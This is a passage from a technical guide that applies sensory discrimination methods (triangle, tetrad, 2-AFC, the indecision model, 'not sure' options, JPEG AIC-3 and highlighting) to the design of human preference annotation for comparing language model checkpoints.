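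Frijters (1980), in *Three-stimulus procedures in olfactory psychophysics*, tested this explanation on 18 employees of a poultry research institute. They sniffed sets of three paper strips dipped in a fragrance chemical, with one strip at a different concentration from the other two. On separate occasions, they had to find the odd strip, the strongest or the weakest. Averaged over the six concentrations he compared with the standard, they were right 47% of the time for the odd strip, 64% for the strongest and 66% for the weakest. For the last two tasks, he counted only the sets in which the odd strip was the correct answer.

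The gap disappeared once Frijters converted the results to d′. For each tenfold change in concentration, d′ rose by 3.9 when people looked for the odd strip and by 3.6 when they looked for the strongest or weakest, a difference well within the margin of error. Practice probably doesn't explain the higher scores on the second task, even though everyone did the "odd" task first, because practice should have raised d′ as well, and d′ was if anything slightly lower.

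### How many judgments each test needs

The decision rule has a large effect on the size of an experiment. Suppose the true d′ is 1 and the tester wants an 80% chance of detecting it in a one-sided test at the 5% level. With p₀ for the chance rate and p₁ for the expected share of right answers, the normal approximation in Christensen's guide gives

n = [(1.645√(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.842√(p₁(1 − p₁))) / (p₁ − p₀)]²

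For 2-AFC, p₀ is 0.5 and p₁ is 0.760. The numerator is 1.182. Dividing it by 0.260 gives 4.54, and squaring that gives 20.6, which rounds up to 21 judgments. For the triangle test, p₀ is 0.333 and p₁ is only 0.418. The numerator is almost the same, at 1.191, but the denominator is 0.085, so the result is 198 judgments. The table adds the other tests and repeats the calculation for a d′ of 0.5.

| Test | Chance rate | Right answers at d′ = 1 | Judgments needed at d′ = 1 | Judgments needed at d′ = 0.5 |
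|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3-AFC | 33.3% | 63.4% | 16 | 65 |
| 2-AFC | 50% | 76.0% | 21 | 79 |
| Tetrad | 33.3% | 49.4% | 56 | about 710 |
| Triangle | 33.3% | 41.8% | 198 | about 2,740 |
| Duo-trio | 50% | 58.2% | 226 | about 3,090 |

The triangle and 3-AFC tests both use three samples and have the same chance rate, but the triangle needs 12 times as many judgments. The gap widens as products become more alike. Halving d′ roughly quadruples the number of judgments needed in the directed tests, where the judge knows which quality to look for, but multiplies it by about 13 or 14 in the three undirected tests. This is because, when d′ is small, the share of right answers rises above chance in proportion to d′ in a directed test, but in proportion to its square in an undirected test. Undirected tests are therefore weakest on close pairs, where a developer most needs help.

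Forced binary choice is more efficient than asking annotators to pick the odd one out, because they know to judge which of the two responses is better, even if "better" is vague. If annotators broadly agree on what counts as better, switching to the odd-one-out question would lose most of the information in each judgment.

These sample sizes are approximate, and under the exact binomial distribution, adding a judgment can lower a test's power. In a 2-AFC test, 21 judgments have a 78% chance of detecting a d′ of 1, but 22 have only a 74% chance because the pass mark rises from 15 right answers to 16. At 23 judgments the pass mark is still 16, and the power reaches 84%. This also happens in larger tests. Christensen shows that in a triangle test for a d′ of 0.9, 297 judgments give 80% power and 300 give 77%. The exact calculation is therefore worth running before settling on a round number.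 *Sensory discrimination power analysis*, a function in the free statistics package sensR, does this for all five tests in the table.

### Whether a fourth sample adds noise

The tetrad needs far fewer judgments than the triangle, but each judgment takes more effort. A judge may confuse the four tastes, or the earlier samples may dull the palate. Either would make impressions more variable, which lowers d′ and could cancel the advantage. By the formulas above, a tetrad with a d′ of about 0.70 needs as many judgments as a triangle with a d′ of 1. The fourth sample would therefore have to make impressions about 40% more variable before the triangle became the better choice.

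Garcia, Ennis and Prinyawiwatkul (2012), in *A large-scale experimental comparison of the tetrad and triangle tests in children*, checked this with children, whom memory and fatigue might affect most. They found that d′ fell in the tetrad test, but not enough to remove its advantage. Hautus, van Hout and colleagues (2022), in *The observed variance of dʹ estimates*, gave orange-flavoured water to seven adults and found no significant difference in average d′ between the triangle test, the tetrad test and the 2-AFC with reminder. With only seven judges, they could easily have missed a moderate drop. They also found that d′ estimates for the hardest comparisons varied less in the reminder test than in the other two.

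In the directed version, the specified tetrad, the judge picks the two sweeter cups out of four. A guess is right one time in six. At a d′ of 1, by the normal approximation, the specified tetrad needs 13 judgments and 2-AFC needs 21. But 13 tetrads use 52 cups and 21 pairs use only 42, so on these figures the extra cups don't seem worthwhile. However, Garcia, Ennis and Prinyawiwatkul (2013) compared the two methods in a large experiment, reported in *Reconsidering the Specified Tetrad Test*, and found that d′ was significantly higher in the tetrad. If their estimates are accurate, one specified tetrad is more powerful than two 2-AFC judgments. They ask for more research before anyone relies on this, which seems right, because the Thurstonian model gives no reason for d′ to rise when judges taste more samples. Perhaps the additional cups helped people work out what the difference was.

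A fourth sample can therefore lower or raise d′, depending on the product and the judges. *A Thurstonian comparison of the Tetrad and Degree of Difference tests* (Ennis and Christensen, 2014) compares the tetrad with a test in which people rate how different two samples are. The tetrad is better in theory, but it would be the worse test if its two additional samples added enough noise.

None of these experiments used text. Readers can reread earlier answers as often as they like and don't get palate fatigue, but comparing four long answers requires them to keep track of a lot of detail. A developer could cheaply test whether the results hold for text by giving the same annotators both a tetrad and a 2-AFC on the same material and comparing the two values of d′.

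### Why a triangle test on one pair of texts says little

All these tests assume that the items are confusable. A judge can mistake one juice recipe for another because two cups of the same juice never give exactly the same impression, but any reader who checks can see that two copies of a text are identical. In a triangle test with two copies of one paracetamol answer and one copy of the other, an annotator could find the odd one by counting lines, and nearly everyone would be right. Wichchukit and O'Mahony note that perfect discrimination makes d′ infinite and the measure inappropriate.

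Such a result would not address the problem with that pair, which was that annotators often overlook the caution when choosing the better answer. The triangle test instructs them to look for any difference, so they would find the extra sentence without having to consider whether it matters. A triangle test can show that people are able to see a difference when they look for one, but they might still miss it in ordinary annotation.

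The speech recordings in Jepsen and Jensen's experiment were easier to test this way because listeners couldn't compare two clips side by side, word for word. There are two ways to make this kind of test meaningful for text.

A test can compare sources instead of individual texts. A language model gives a different answer each time it samples, so two answers from one checkpoint (a saved version of a model) differ from each other as well as from the answers of another checkpoint. The annotator therefore has to notice what the answers from one checkpoint have in common, because spotting a difference in wording doesn't help. Food samples also vary, though less, and Wichchukit and O'Mahony count this unevenness as an "external" source of noise. In text, this variation may be larger than the variation in the reader's impressions.

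When each checkpoint's answers vary from one sample to the next, d′ is the distance between the two checkpoints' average answers, divided by a spread that includes this variation. Lowering the sampling temperature, which controls how random the answers are, makes each checkpoint's answers vary less, so d′ will probably rise even though neither model has changed. A published d′ for two models would be hard to interpret without the sampling settings.

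The other way is to name a quality, for example by asking which of two answers is easier to follow. This gives a 2-AFC test that annotators can't pass by matching words, but it still needs an answer key. If a developer trained the new checkpoint to write more clearly, the "right" answer can be the new checkpoint's response, and each prompt supplies one trial. The juice maker knows which recipe contains more sweetener, but the developer doesn't know that the training worked, and it may have made the answers harder to follow. The test should therefore be two-sided, which raises the number of judgments needed at a d′ of 1 from 21 to 27, still about half of what an undirected tetrad needs. But annotators who are looking for clarity won't report it if the new checkpoint has become condescending.

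### A tetrad test for two checkpoints

Suppose a developer has retrained a model on medical questions and doesn't know what else may have changed. A tetrad test could run like this:

1. Choose 60 prompts about medicines.
2. For each prompt, sample two answers from the old checkpoint and two from the new one, with the same settings.
3. Shuffle the four answers, show them together, and ask an annotator to sort them into the two pairs that seem most alike.
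4. Count the prompts on which the pairs match the checkpoints.

The wording in step 3 matters. Frijters observed that people in triangle tests often find all three samples different, which makes "which is the odd one?" a strange question. He suggested asking which two are most similar instead. His advice applies even more strongly to sampled text, because all the answers really are different.

An annotator sorting four answers into pairs, two from each checkpoint, might mainly notice how cautious the answers are. On one prompt, the old checkpoint's answers strike the annotator as 2 and 3 on a private scale and the new checkpoint's as 5 and 6, so the annotator sorts them correctly. On the next prompt, the old checkpoint happens to produce one unusually careful answer. The impressions are now 2 and 5.5 for the old checkpoint and 5 and 6 for the new one, so the annotator pairs the new checkpoint's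 5 with the old checkpoint's 2. Such mistakes are rare when the checkpoints differ a lot and common when they differ slightly.

If the checkpoints were identical, annotators would match the pairs correctly on about 20 of the 60 prompts. This holds whatever rule they use, because all four answers would come from the same source and the labels "old" and "new" would be arbitrary. A count of 27 or more is significant at the 5% level, and the test has a 79% chance of reaching that if d′ is 1. Guessing would produce a count of 30 or more less than once in a hundred tests. A count of 30 corresponds to a d′ of about 1.02, with a 95% interval from roughly 0.5 to 1.4. As a rule of thumb, Bi and Kuesten (2025), in *Thurstonian Scaling for Sensory Discrimination Methods*, call a d′ of 0.5 to 1 a small difference and 1 to 2 a moderate one, so the difference here could be small or moderate.

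Each of the 60 judgments must come from a different prompt. If ten annotators all judged the same six sets of four answers, their judgments would not be independent. When two answers in a set happen to resemble each other, perhaps because both mention ibuprofen, most of the ten annotators will group them together. The developer would therefore have only six independent trials.

Text also breaks one of the conditions Frijters set for his formulas, that the items differ only in the strength of a single quality. Answers about medicines vary in length, layout, tone and content, and an annotator may sort by tone on one prompt and by layout on the next. The significance test is still valid because the chance rate is still one third. The d′ of 1.02 is less well supported. It's reasonable to use it to compare one pair of checkpoints with another under the same procedure, but a 2-AFC test on a named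 quality may give a different number.

If annotators briefly explain how they sorted the answers, the developer learns which quality to ask about next. For example, twenty people might mention that one pair of answers opened with a disclaimer. A 2-AFC test of that quality, with new prompts and new samples, would then measure the difference at much lower cost. Reusing the first set of answers would be circular, because the developer chose the question after seeing what stood out in them.

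Sometimes the developer hopes that people can't tell the checkpoints apart, for instance after compressing a model to make it cheaper to run. A non-significant tetrad result is poor evidence for this, because the test may have been too small. Sensory scientists instead use a similarity test, in which they assume the difference is too large and check whether the data rule that out. Christensen gives a duo-trio example with 100 judgments. To show that people detect the difference in fewer than a third of trials and guess in the rest, the tester needs no more than 58 correct answers. Two indistinguishable products pass 96% of the time. If people detect a difference in a fifth of trials, the products are still within the limit but pass only 38% of the time. A developer who will tolerate a small difference needs a much larger test to confirm that it is small.

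### What a detected difference leaves open

In the example, 30 correct sortings out of 60 show that annotators can tell the two checkpoints apart, but not which one gives better answers. The count would be the same whether annotators recognised the new checkpoint by its useful warnings, its bullet points or its habit of opening with "Great question". According to ASTM, the duo-trio test gives neither the direction nor the size of a difference and does not identify the quality responsible. The tester can estimate the size with a Thurstonian model, but only in terms of how easily people detect the difference. Whether they care about it is a separate question, as Jepsen and Jensen's experiment showed. Bi and Kuesten likewise treat a high d′ as a reason to look further if the difference might affect what consumers prefer.

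Tetrad results can't be used directly to train a reward model, because sorting four answers correctly doesn't show which response is better. Researchers can add a preference question to the same task, but singling out a sample as odd may bias how people then feel about it.

The test is most useful before or alongside preference labelling, when the vote is about even. Suppose annotators compare the two medical checkpoints and choose the new one 51% of the time. If they can't sort the answers by checkpoint, more preference labels would probably be wasted, at least for these prompts and annotators. If they can sort them easily, the even vote probably reflects a trade-off or a split among the annotators, and more detailed questions would be worth paying for. The difference test adds little when one checkpoint is clearly better, because a preference vote will usually show that with fewer judgments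 than a tetrad.

A failure to tell the checkpoints apart can also mislead the developer. The tetrad averages over prompts, so a change that matters on one prompt in 50 will affect one or two trials out of 60, too few to distinguish from guessing. If the new checkpoint occasionally leaves out the warning about other products that contain paracetamol, annotators could sort at chance level and the developer might conclude that the two checkpoints were interchangeable. To find a fault like that, the developer has to choose prompts on which the warning matters and ask annotators about it explicitly.

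## Choosing the answer options

However well the developer words the question, the answers on offer also shape the label. For the two paracetamol responses there are four common formats:

| Format | What the annotator can answer |
|---|---|
| Forced binary choice | Left or right |
| Three options | Left, right or "not sure" |
| Graded strength | Left or right, and "slightly better", "better" or "much better" |
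| Separate scores | A number for each response, for example from 1 to 7 |

The choice of answer options matters most when the annotator barely perceives a difference. Developers have usually handled such cases by forbidding ties. *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (2024) noted that annotation guidelines typically ruled out ties explicitly, and that no substantial preference dataset with annotated ties existed at the time.

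In the 1850s, Gustav Fechner, who founded psychophysics (the study of how sensations depend on physical stimuli), ran experiments on lifted weights without an undecided answer. He then discarded them all and allowed that answer from then on. *The Do's and Don'ts of Psychophysical Methods for Interpretability of Psychometric Functions* (García-Pérez and Alcalá-Quintana, 2019) reports that the option survived until signal detection theory, the framework behind d′, displaced it in the twentieth century.

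### The indecision model

In the standard Thurstonian model, one impression is always stronger, so the judge never has to guess. Yet experimenters routinely tell people to guess when they can't decide. García-Pérez and Alcalá-Quintana, two psychologists in Madrid, developed the indecision model to remove this contradiction. Applied to two responses on a screen, it works like this:

1. Each response leaves an impression, and the annotator perceives the difference between them, D (right minus left). D varies from one occasion to the next, with a standard deviation of √2 in d′ units.
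2. The annotator has two boundaries, δ₁ and δ₂. If D is below δ₁, the left response seems better. If D is above δ₂, the right one does.
3. If D falls between the boundaries, the annotator is undecided.
4. With three options, the annotator can report this. In a forced binary choice the annotator has to guess, and picks the left response with probability ξ (xi), which need not be one half.

If m is the average of D, then

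P(left seems better) = Φ((δ₁ − m)/√2)

P(right seems better) = 1 − Φ((δ₂ − m)/√2)

P(answers "left" when forced) = P(left seems better) + ξ × P(undecided)

Suppose the paracetamol response with the caution is better by a d′ of 0.5, the boundaries are −1 and 1, and an undecided annotator guesses "left" 80% of the time.

| Position of the caution | Caution seems better | Undecided | Other seems better | Picks the caution when forced |
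|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 36.2% | 49.4% | 14.4% | 75.7% |
| Right | 36.2% | 49.4% | 14.4% | 46.1% |

The annotator perceives the responses the same way in both rows, but the forced choices differ by 30 percentage points. If the interface always put the answer with the caution on the right, the developer would conclude that annotators slightly prefer the answer without it. Randomising the order brings the share choosing the answer with the caution to 61%, which favours the better response but understates its lead. Because half of the judgments are guesses, the usual formula gives a d′ of 0.39 instead of 0.5.

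A third option keeps the guesses apart from the real preferences. The developer can convert the shares for and against the caution into normal quantiles (z) and solve for d′:

d′ = [z(0.362) − z(0.144)] / √2 = (−0.35 + 1.06) / 1.41 = 0.50

The same two shares also give the boundaries, which can't be determined from forced choices alone. The 75.7% and 46.1% would be explained equally well by an annotator who was never undecided but picked the right-hand response only when it seemed better by at least 0.56, in which case d′ would be 0.42. *Interval bias in 2AFC detection tasks* (2011) reports that these two explanations fit forced-choice data indistinguishably but give meaningfully different estimates of sensitivity.

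The boundaries can be lopsided, which a third option alone won't correct. With boundaries at −0.5 and 1.5, the caution wins by 50% to 8% when it is on the left, but the two responses tie at 24% each when it is on the right. The developer can still recover the d′ of 0.5, but only by analysing the two orders separately. García-Pérez and Alcalá-Quintana therefore advise against ever pooling the two orders.

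Guessing habits do shift results in this way. García-Pérez and Alcalá-Quintana describe an experiment by Morgan and colleagues in which people judged whether a mark lay to the left or right of a line's midpoint. Telling people which side to choose when uncertain moved the apparent midpoint far to the left or right.

### Simulations and reanalyses

*The Indecision Model of Psychophysical Performance in Dual-Presentation Tasks* (García-Pérez and Alcalá-Quintana, 2017) compared the formats by simulating 2,000 observers. Each observer gave 880 judgments per format, 40 at each of 11 stimulus levels in each of the two presentation orders. The three-option format produced the most accurate estimates and forced choice the least accurate. The same-different test did better than forced choice, unlike in the standard Thurstonian calculation, because merging "left" and "right" answers into "different"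 harms the estimates less than mixing guesses into both.

The simulated data came from the indecision model, so they show how much the third option helps only if that model is correct. The simulations also assume very hesitant observers. The boundaries lay at least 2 units from zero on each side, so observers would be undecided about two identical stimuli at least 84% of the time. This hesitancy makes forced choice look bad because so many of its answers are guesses.

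The reanalyses of seven published examples are more persuasive. In two of them, the same two people compared a vertical line with a horizontal one, once with three options and once with forced choice. Orientation affects how long a line looks. With three options, a model that ignored this effect fitted the data very badly. With forced choice, the same model fitted almost as well as one that included the effect, because a habit of guessing "vertical" or "horizontal" when undecided could produce the same results.

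An undecided annotator might habitually guess the longer response. When annotators have to choose one of the two responses, this habit looks the same as a real preference for length. If they can answer "not sure", fewer of these guesses end up in the reward model's training data.

### A test of "not sure" on 235 people

In *Relaxed forced choice improves performance of visual quality assessment methods*, Jenadeleh, Zagermann and colleagues (2023) tested the third option, a "not sure" button, on online workers. People saw two images of random dots for five seconds and said which had more. One image always had 300 dots and the other had between 302 and 340, so every question had a right answer. Each person judged 40 pairs by forced choice and 40 with the "not sure" button, in an order the researchers randomised by format. After each set, people filled in the NASA Task Load Index, a questionnaire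 that measures workload on six scales from 0 to 100. The researchers excluded 19 of the 254 participants for failing easy checks or skipping questions.

| Measure | Forced choice | With "not sure" |
|---|---|---|
| Overall workload (median) | 57.5 | 57.5 |
| Mental demand (median) | 77.5 | 75.0 |
| Misfit between model and data (deviance) | 37.0 | 23.3 |
| Rank correlation with the true number of dots | 0.83 | 0.87 |
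| Just noticeable difference, in dots | 25.2 | 27.1 |

The results support the third option less strongly than Jenadeleh and colleagues' conclusion suggests. Mental demand was the only one of the six scales to differ significantly, and that difference would not be significant after correcting for testing all six. The gap in correlation is small relative to its uncertainty, since the two confidence intervals were 0.13 and 0.11 wide. The best evidence is that the forced choices departed from the fitted curve by more than chance would explain (p = 0.008), while the answers collected with the "not sure" option did not (p = 0.27).

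Earlier experiments they cite were also mildly favourable. One on hearing-aid preferences found higher test-retest reliability with a "not sure" option, and another, with six listeners, found a slight gain in efficiency. The hearing-aid result may be more relevant to annotation because it concerns preferences, which have no right answer.

### Why a forced guess can be worth having

The dot experiment also provides some support for forced choice. People were right in 71.7% of forced choices. When they had the third option, they used it 10% of the time, and counting half of those answers as right gives an accuracy of 70.3%. If undecided people guessed blindly, the two figures should be about equal. The difference implies that the forced guesses were right about 65% of the time, assuming that people would have answered the other questions the same way. This estimate is rough (the 95% interval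 is about 52% to 78%), but it suggests that the guesses carried some information.

Some people may also have pressed "not sure" on pairs they could have judged. People used it for 14% of the hardest pairs, where the images differed by two dots in 300, and for 6% of the easiest. Its use should have fallen more steeply if people pressed it only when they couldn't decide. Even on the hardest pairs, people claimed to see a difference 86% of the time.

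A guess can carry information because an impression between the boundaries still leans one way. In the paracetamol example, annotators who guessed in that direction would be right in 56% of undecided cases. The next table gives the number of judgments needed for an 80% chance of detecting a d′ of 0.5, using the same approximation as for the difference tests. It assumes that the order is balanced and that, with three options, the developer tests only the answers that name a winner.

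| Format and behaviour when undecided | "Not sure" answers | Judgments needed |
|---|---|---|
| Three options, boundaries at ±1 | 49% | 62 |
| Forced choice, annotators follow the lean | – | 79 |
| Three options, boundaries at ±2 | 82% | 89 |
| Forced choice, annotators guess blindly between ±1 | – | 129 |
| Three options, boundaries at ±3 | 95% | about 220 |

A "not sure" option used in moderation works better than forced choice, even when annotators' guesses are well informed, because it separates clear impressions from faint ones. But annotators who choose "not sure" too readily discard so much information that forced choice would have been better, provided that their guesses are informed. In the 2017 reanalyses, some observers were undecided over a much wider range of differences than others.

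An annotator can also avoid work by choosing the third option, "not sure", without reading either response. Including a few pairs with an obvious difference will reveal who does this often.

Developers can get the benefits of both formats by asking annotators who answer "not sure" which response they would pick if they had to. *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties* (2024) uses the same idea to derive a dataset without ties from one with ties, assuming that people choose at random between tied responses. A developer can test that assumption by checking whether different annotators pick the same response more than half the time. If they do, their choices aren't random, though they may only reflect a shared habit of picking the longer response. The follow-up question adds one click, and only for pairs marked "not sure".

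### What to do with the "not sure" answers

Fechner counted each undecided answer as half a vote for each side, and Jenadeleh and colleagues did the same. This is simple and adds no random noise, but it pulls every result towards 50%. In the paracetamol example, 36% for the caution, 49% undecided and 14% against become 61% to 39%, and d′ is 0.39, the same as if the undecided annotators had guessed. The method also discards what the third option measured, including whether an even vote came from indifference or from firm disagreement.

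Discarding the undecided answers errs in the opposite direction. The caution then wins by 71% to 29%, which gives a d′ of 0.80. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) compares several ways of handling ties in votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two anonymous models, and describes estimates that discard ties as optimistic. Discarding ties is still common in training. For example, Khorasani and colleagues left out 1,911 of the 8,677 training comparisons in HelpSteer2 because they were ties. However the training method handles ties, the developer should store the three counts separately.

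A tie may not mean that the responses are equally good. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* found that ties were most common between models with nearly even records, with a correlation of −0.575 between the tie rate and the winning margin. *Drawing Conclusions from Draws* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found almost no such pattern in individual votes from the same website. Ties made up 30–40% of the votes and were only slightly rarer when the models' ratings were furthest apart. They were 37% more likely on the queries that the language model GPT-4.1 rated as easiest, and 35% more likely on the most objective ones. When Tang and colleagues stopped updating the models' ratings after a tie, the ratings predicted votes slightly better.

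The two findings may be compatible. Averaging over hundreds of votes removes most of the variation between prompts, so a tendency that is weak in single votes can look strong in the averages. The second finding is a bigger problem for ranking models than for training a reward model. When two models both name the capital of France correctly, the draw is poor evidence that they are equally capable, but their answers may well deserve equal scores.

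"Not sure" can also mean that the responses are good in different ways, or that the annotator isn't qualified to judge. It would be easy to offer "equally good" and "I can't judge" as separate buttons, and the developer could then send the pairs marked "I can't judge" to an expert. Separate buttons won't help when an annotator misses the caution, though. That person will sincerely answer "equally good", and the reward model will learn from the label that the caution adds no value.

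### Why "slightly better" has no fixed size

If annotators can answer "slightly better" or "much better", they must also decide how large a perceived difference counts as "much better". Suppose two annotators perceive a pair in the same way, with a d′ of 1, but one says "much better" when the perceived difference exceeds 1.5 and the other when it exceeds 3. The first will call the better response "much better" 36% of the time and the second only 8%, although both prefer it equally often.

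When the two annotators choose the better response, "slightly" means an average perceived difference of 0.8 for the first annotator and 1.3 for the second, while "much" means 2.5 and 3.6. The difference for "much" is about three times the difference for "slightly" for both, but this ratio would change if the boundaries between the options were different.

Khorasani and colleagues code their three grades as 1, 2 and 3 by default, which treats the steps between grades as equal, though they acknowledge that their evidence doesn't establish this. They also point out that the boundaries an annotator uses between grades are not the same thing as the margins a training method attaches to the grades. Calculating the boundaries would require a full model of how people choose each grade, including ties.

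Grades are also ambiguous because they can express either the size of the difference or the annotator's confidence. One annotator may be certain that correcting a typo makes a response slightly better, while another suspects that one response gives a dangerously wrong dose. If both answer "slightly better", the reward model is trained on the same label for both pairs, even though the second might involve a serious error. Khorasani and colleagues note that they can't tell from their data whether a gap in quality is large or only large relative to the noise. Asking "How much better?" and "How sure are you?" separately would help but take longer.

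Adding grades still carries little risk, because a developer who distrusts them can ignore them and keep only the annotator's choice of response. Grades are safest for comparing answers from the same annotator. Using them across annotators requires estimating where each person's boundaries between grades lie, and a single annotator may judge too few pairs for that.

### Scoring each response separately

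When there are many responses, scoring each one separately takes fewer judgments than comparing every pair. Ten responses need ten scores, but comparing every pair would take 45 judgments. However, a score depends on the annotator's standard as well as on the response. García-Pérez and Alcalá-Quintana advise against judging items one at a time because the results can't separate what people perceived from the standard they applied. In PRISM, one person's scores for the same reply could differ widely.

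When an annotator compares two responses directly, a strict mood affects their judgment of both and largely cancels out, but it doesn't cancel if they score the responses on different days. Suppose the annotator's standard varies from day to day as much as their impressions of the responses do. A d′ of 0.5 then shrinks to 0.35, the chance of scoring the better response higher falls from 64% to 60%, and the number of judgments needed roughly doubles, from 79 to 157. A coarse scale makes this worse because both responses will often get the same score.

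An experiment on photographs gives only weak evidence for using separate judgments in annotation. In *A Comparative Analysis of the Three-Alternative Forced Choice Method*, Cherepkova, Amirshahi and Pedersen had 15 people find their preferred contrast for 499 images, first by repeatedly choosing among three versions and later by moving a slider. With the slider, people were more consistent on repeated images and finished a set of 120 in about 8 minutes instead of an hour and a half. But the choice method took 10 to 30 choices per image, so a single choice took about as long as a single slider setting. The slider also stayed where the person had left it for the previous image, so people who barely moved it would look consistent. The preferences from the two methods hardly correlated, and Cherepkova and colleagues conclude that neither can replace the other. Adjusting an image is also quite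 different from scoring a text.

### Matching the format to the purpose

The right format depends on what the developer will do with the answers:

- For training data in which most pairs differ clearly, use forced binary choice. Annotators will seldom be undecided, so a third option has little to record.
- For close pairs in training data, offer "equally good" and "I can't judge", and ask anyone who picks "equally good" which way they lean. If the leanings don't agree across annotators, or agree only because everyone picks the longer response, drop the follow-up and keep the ties.
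- To measure how large a preference is, for example between two checkpoints, use three options, show both orders equally often and analyse them separately.
- To find the pairs that deserve more labels or an expert's attention, ask for preference strength and compare each annotator's grades with that annotator's other grades.
- To check whether a response meets a fixed standard, score it separately on that standard. Whether an answer about paracetamol warns that other medicines contain it is a question about one response, and a comparison can't settle it when both responses leave the warning out.

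## Presenting the responses so that small differences are easier to see

Changing the answer buttons won't help an annotator who overlooks the caution in the paracetamol answer. The developer can instead present the two responses in a way that makes the difference easier to notice. The most developed procedure for this comes from image compression. JPEG, the committee behind the image format of the same name, calls it AIC-3, for "assessment of image coding". It became an international standard in February 2026, titled *Information technology — JPEG AIC Assessment of image coding* (ISO, 2026).

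### Exaggerating the damage, then correcting for it

Photographers and websites mostly use compression so mild that its damage is hard to see, and ordinary rating scales work badly in that range. In an older dataset cited in *AIC-3 and HDR image quality assessment* (Sneyers, Jenadeleh and Saupe, 2025), the two mildest levels of compression received average ratings of 5.78 and 5.70, and the confidence interval of one lay entirely inside that of the other. Direct comparison is more sensitive, but it also struggles with differences below about 0.2 JND, according to *Subjective Image Quality Assessment with Boosted Triplet Comparisons* (Men, Lin and colleagues, 2021), the work that AIC-3 grew out of. At 0.2 JND, people pick the less damaged image about 55% of the time. By the approximation used for the difference tests, a tester would need more than 500 comparisons for an 80% chance of detecting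 that preference.

AIC-3 exaggerates the damage and later corrects for the exaggeration:

1. The tester takes a source image and two compressed versions of it, and puts the compressed versions side by side.
2. Software enlarges the images to twice their width and height.
3. It doubles the difference between each compressed version and the source, pixel by pixel. If a pixel has a red value of 100 in the source and 103 after compression, the viewer gets 106.
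4. On each side of the screen, the compressed version alternates with the source at 10 Hz, so that each appears for a tenth of a second. Undamaged areas stay still and damaged areas flicker.
5. The viewer says which side flickers more, or answers "not sure".
6. A Thurstonian model turns the answers into a scale in JND units, with the source at zero.
7. Viewers also compare a smaller set of unaltered images. They can switch both sides to the source with a button, and they say which image has the stronger distortion.
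8. The tester uses these plain comparisons to convert the exaggerated scale back to ordinary viewing.

If x is an image's distance from the source on the exaggerated scale, step 8 converts it to a distance of ax + bx² in ordinary viewing. The formula has no constant term because the source is at zero on both scales. With a = 0.4 and b = 0.05, for example, an exaggerated distance of 2 JND becomes 1 JND, and 4 JND becomes 2.4 JND.

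Testolina, Jenadeleh and colleagues tried the method on a large scale in *Fine-grained subjective visual quality assessment for high-fidelity compressed images* (2024). They made 250 images by compressing five photographs with five methods at ten levels each, and collected about 440,000 responses from online workers. The exaggerated scale was about twice as large as the plain one, and they report that this made the converted values about twice as precise. A tester would need roughly four times as many plain comparisons to get the same precision.

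They also tested whether one conversion formula would work for all the images. Using a separate formula for each combination of photograph and compression method fit best, even after a penalty for the extra parameters.

Testolina and colleagues discarded almost half of the batches of answers they collected from online workers. They kept a batch only if it was right on at least 70% of the comparisons between the source and the most damaged version, which should be easy. That left 615 of the 1,166 exaggerated batches and 260 of the 494 plain ones, or 53% of each. The problem seems to be crowdsourcing rather than the method, because Sneyers and colleagues had to discard only 12 of 288 sessions when they ran AIC-3 in four laboratories.

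Some of the online comparisons showed the same compressed image on both sides. Workers chose "Right" clearly more often than "Left", but this bias disappeared once the unreliable batches were removed. Testolina and colleagues conclude that careless workers caused it. This is convincing because the filter didn't use the identical images. Someone who always clicks "Right" would get only about half of the easy comparisons right and so fail the 70% test. Careful viewers who click "Right" only when undecided would pass, and the bias would remain, so there can't have been many of them unless others favoured "Left" equally.

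The laboratory experiment also gives a direct comparison of exaggerated and plain viewing, with 17,280 responses to each. The exaggeration there consisted of zoom and flicker. These are the results for images one or two compression levels apart:

| Gap | Viewing | Correct | Wrong | Not sure | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One level | Exaggerated | 63.7% | 4.7% | 31.6% | 5.7 s |
| One level | Plain | 56.0% | 8.0% | 35.9% | 10.8 s |
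| Two levels | Exaggerated | 86.5% | 1.6% | 11.8% | 4.7 s |
| Two levels | Plain | 72.0% | 5.2% | 22.8% | 9.4 s |

With the exaggerated comparisons, people were more accurate and took about half the time. It is unusual for an aid to improve both accuracy and speed, and none of the aids for text has matched this result.

Other researchers have since applied the method to JPEG AI, a newer kind of compression that uses a neural network, and gathered 96,200 responses from 459 people (*Subjective Visual Quality Assessment for High-Fidelity Learning-Based Image Compression*, 2025). JPEG (2026) has released analysis software in MATLAB and plans a Python version. The committee is now working on AIC-4, which will cover automatic measures of image quality. Jenadeleh, Sneyers and colleagues (2026), in *JPEG AIC2026*, prepared 9,618 test images for it and ran 36 existing measures on them. The measures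 disagreed more as the steps between images got smaller, so human judgments are still more trustworthy for small differences.

### What text lacks

The standard distinguishes two meanings of image quality. *Fidelity* is how closely an image matches its source, and *appeal* is how pleasing it looks, regardless of the source. AIC-3 measures only fidelity. By definition, no image can have higher fidelity than its source, so the tester knows that any difference from the source makes an image worse and can enlarge that difference.

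An answer about paracetamol has no original version to compare it with. "Which is better?" is a question about appeal in this sense, as well as correctness and safety, and a response can be better than any reference a developer might write. There is also no obvious way to double a difference in text. Writing the caution twice, or in stronger words, would produce a different response that people might like less.

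The remaining tools can draw attention to a difference but can't make it larger. The simplest is a program that lines up the two responses and colours the words found in only one. On the paracetamol pair, it would colour the caution and nothing else. It works less well on two answers that a model generated separately, because they may share so few phrases that nearly everything is coloured.

### What highlighting does to readers

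Good evidence on highlighting comes from *QE4PE* (Sarti, Zouhar and colleagues, 2025), in which 24 professional translators corrected machine translations from English into Italian or Dutch. Some saw plain text, and others saw likely errors highlighted. The researchers had planted 13 serious errors, such as altered numbers and missing negations, and translators with highlights fixed 16–20% more of them. Highlighting did not make translators consistently faster. Most said it had not helped them find errors, and several found it distracting.

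Highlighting can also change how people treat the rest of the text. To check this, Sarti and colleagues measured how often translators who had seen plain text edited the passages that would have been highlighted. The next table shows the results for the best highlights, which marked places where at least two of three earlier translators had made a change. The last column is calculated from the ratios they report.

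| Language | Highlights | Share edited in marked text | Share edited elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italian | Shown | 37% | 8% |
| Italian | Not shown | 18% | 3% |
| Dutch | Shown | 26% | 6% |
| Dutch | Not shown | 28% | 11% |

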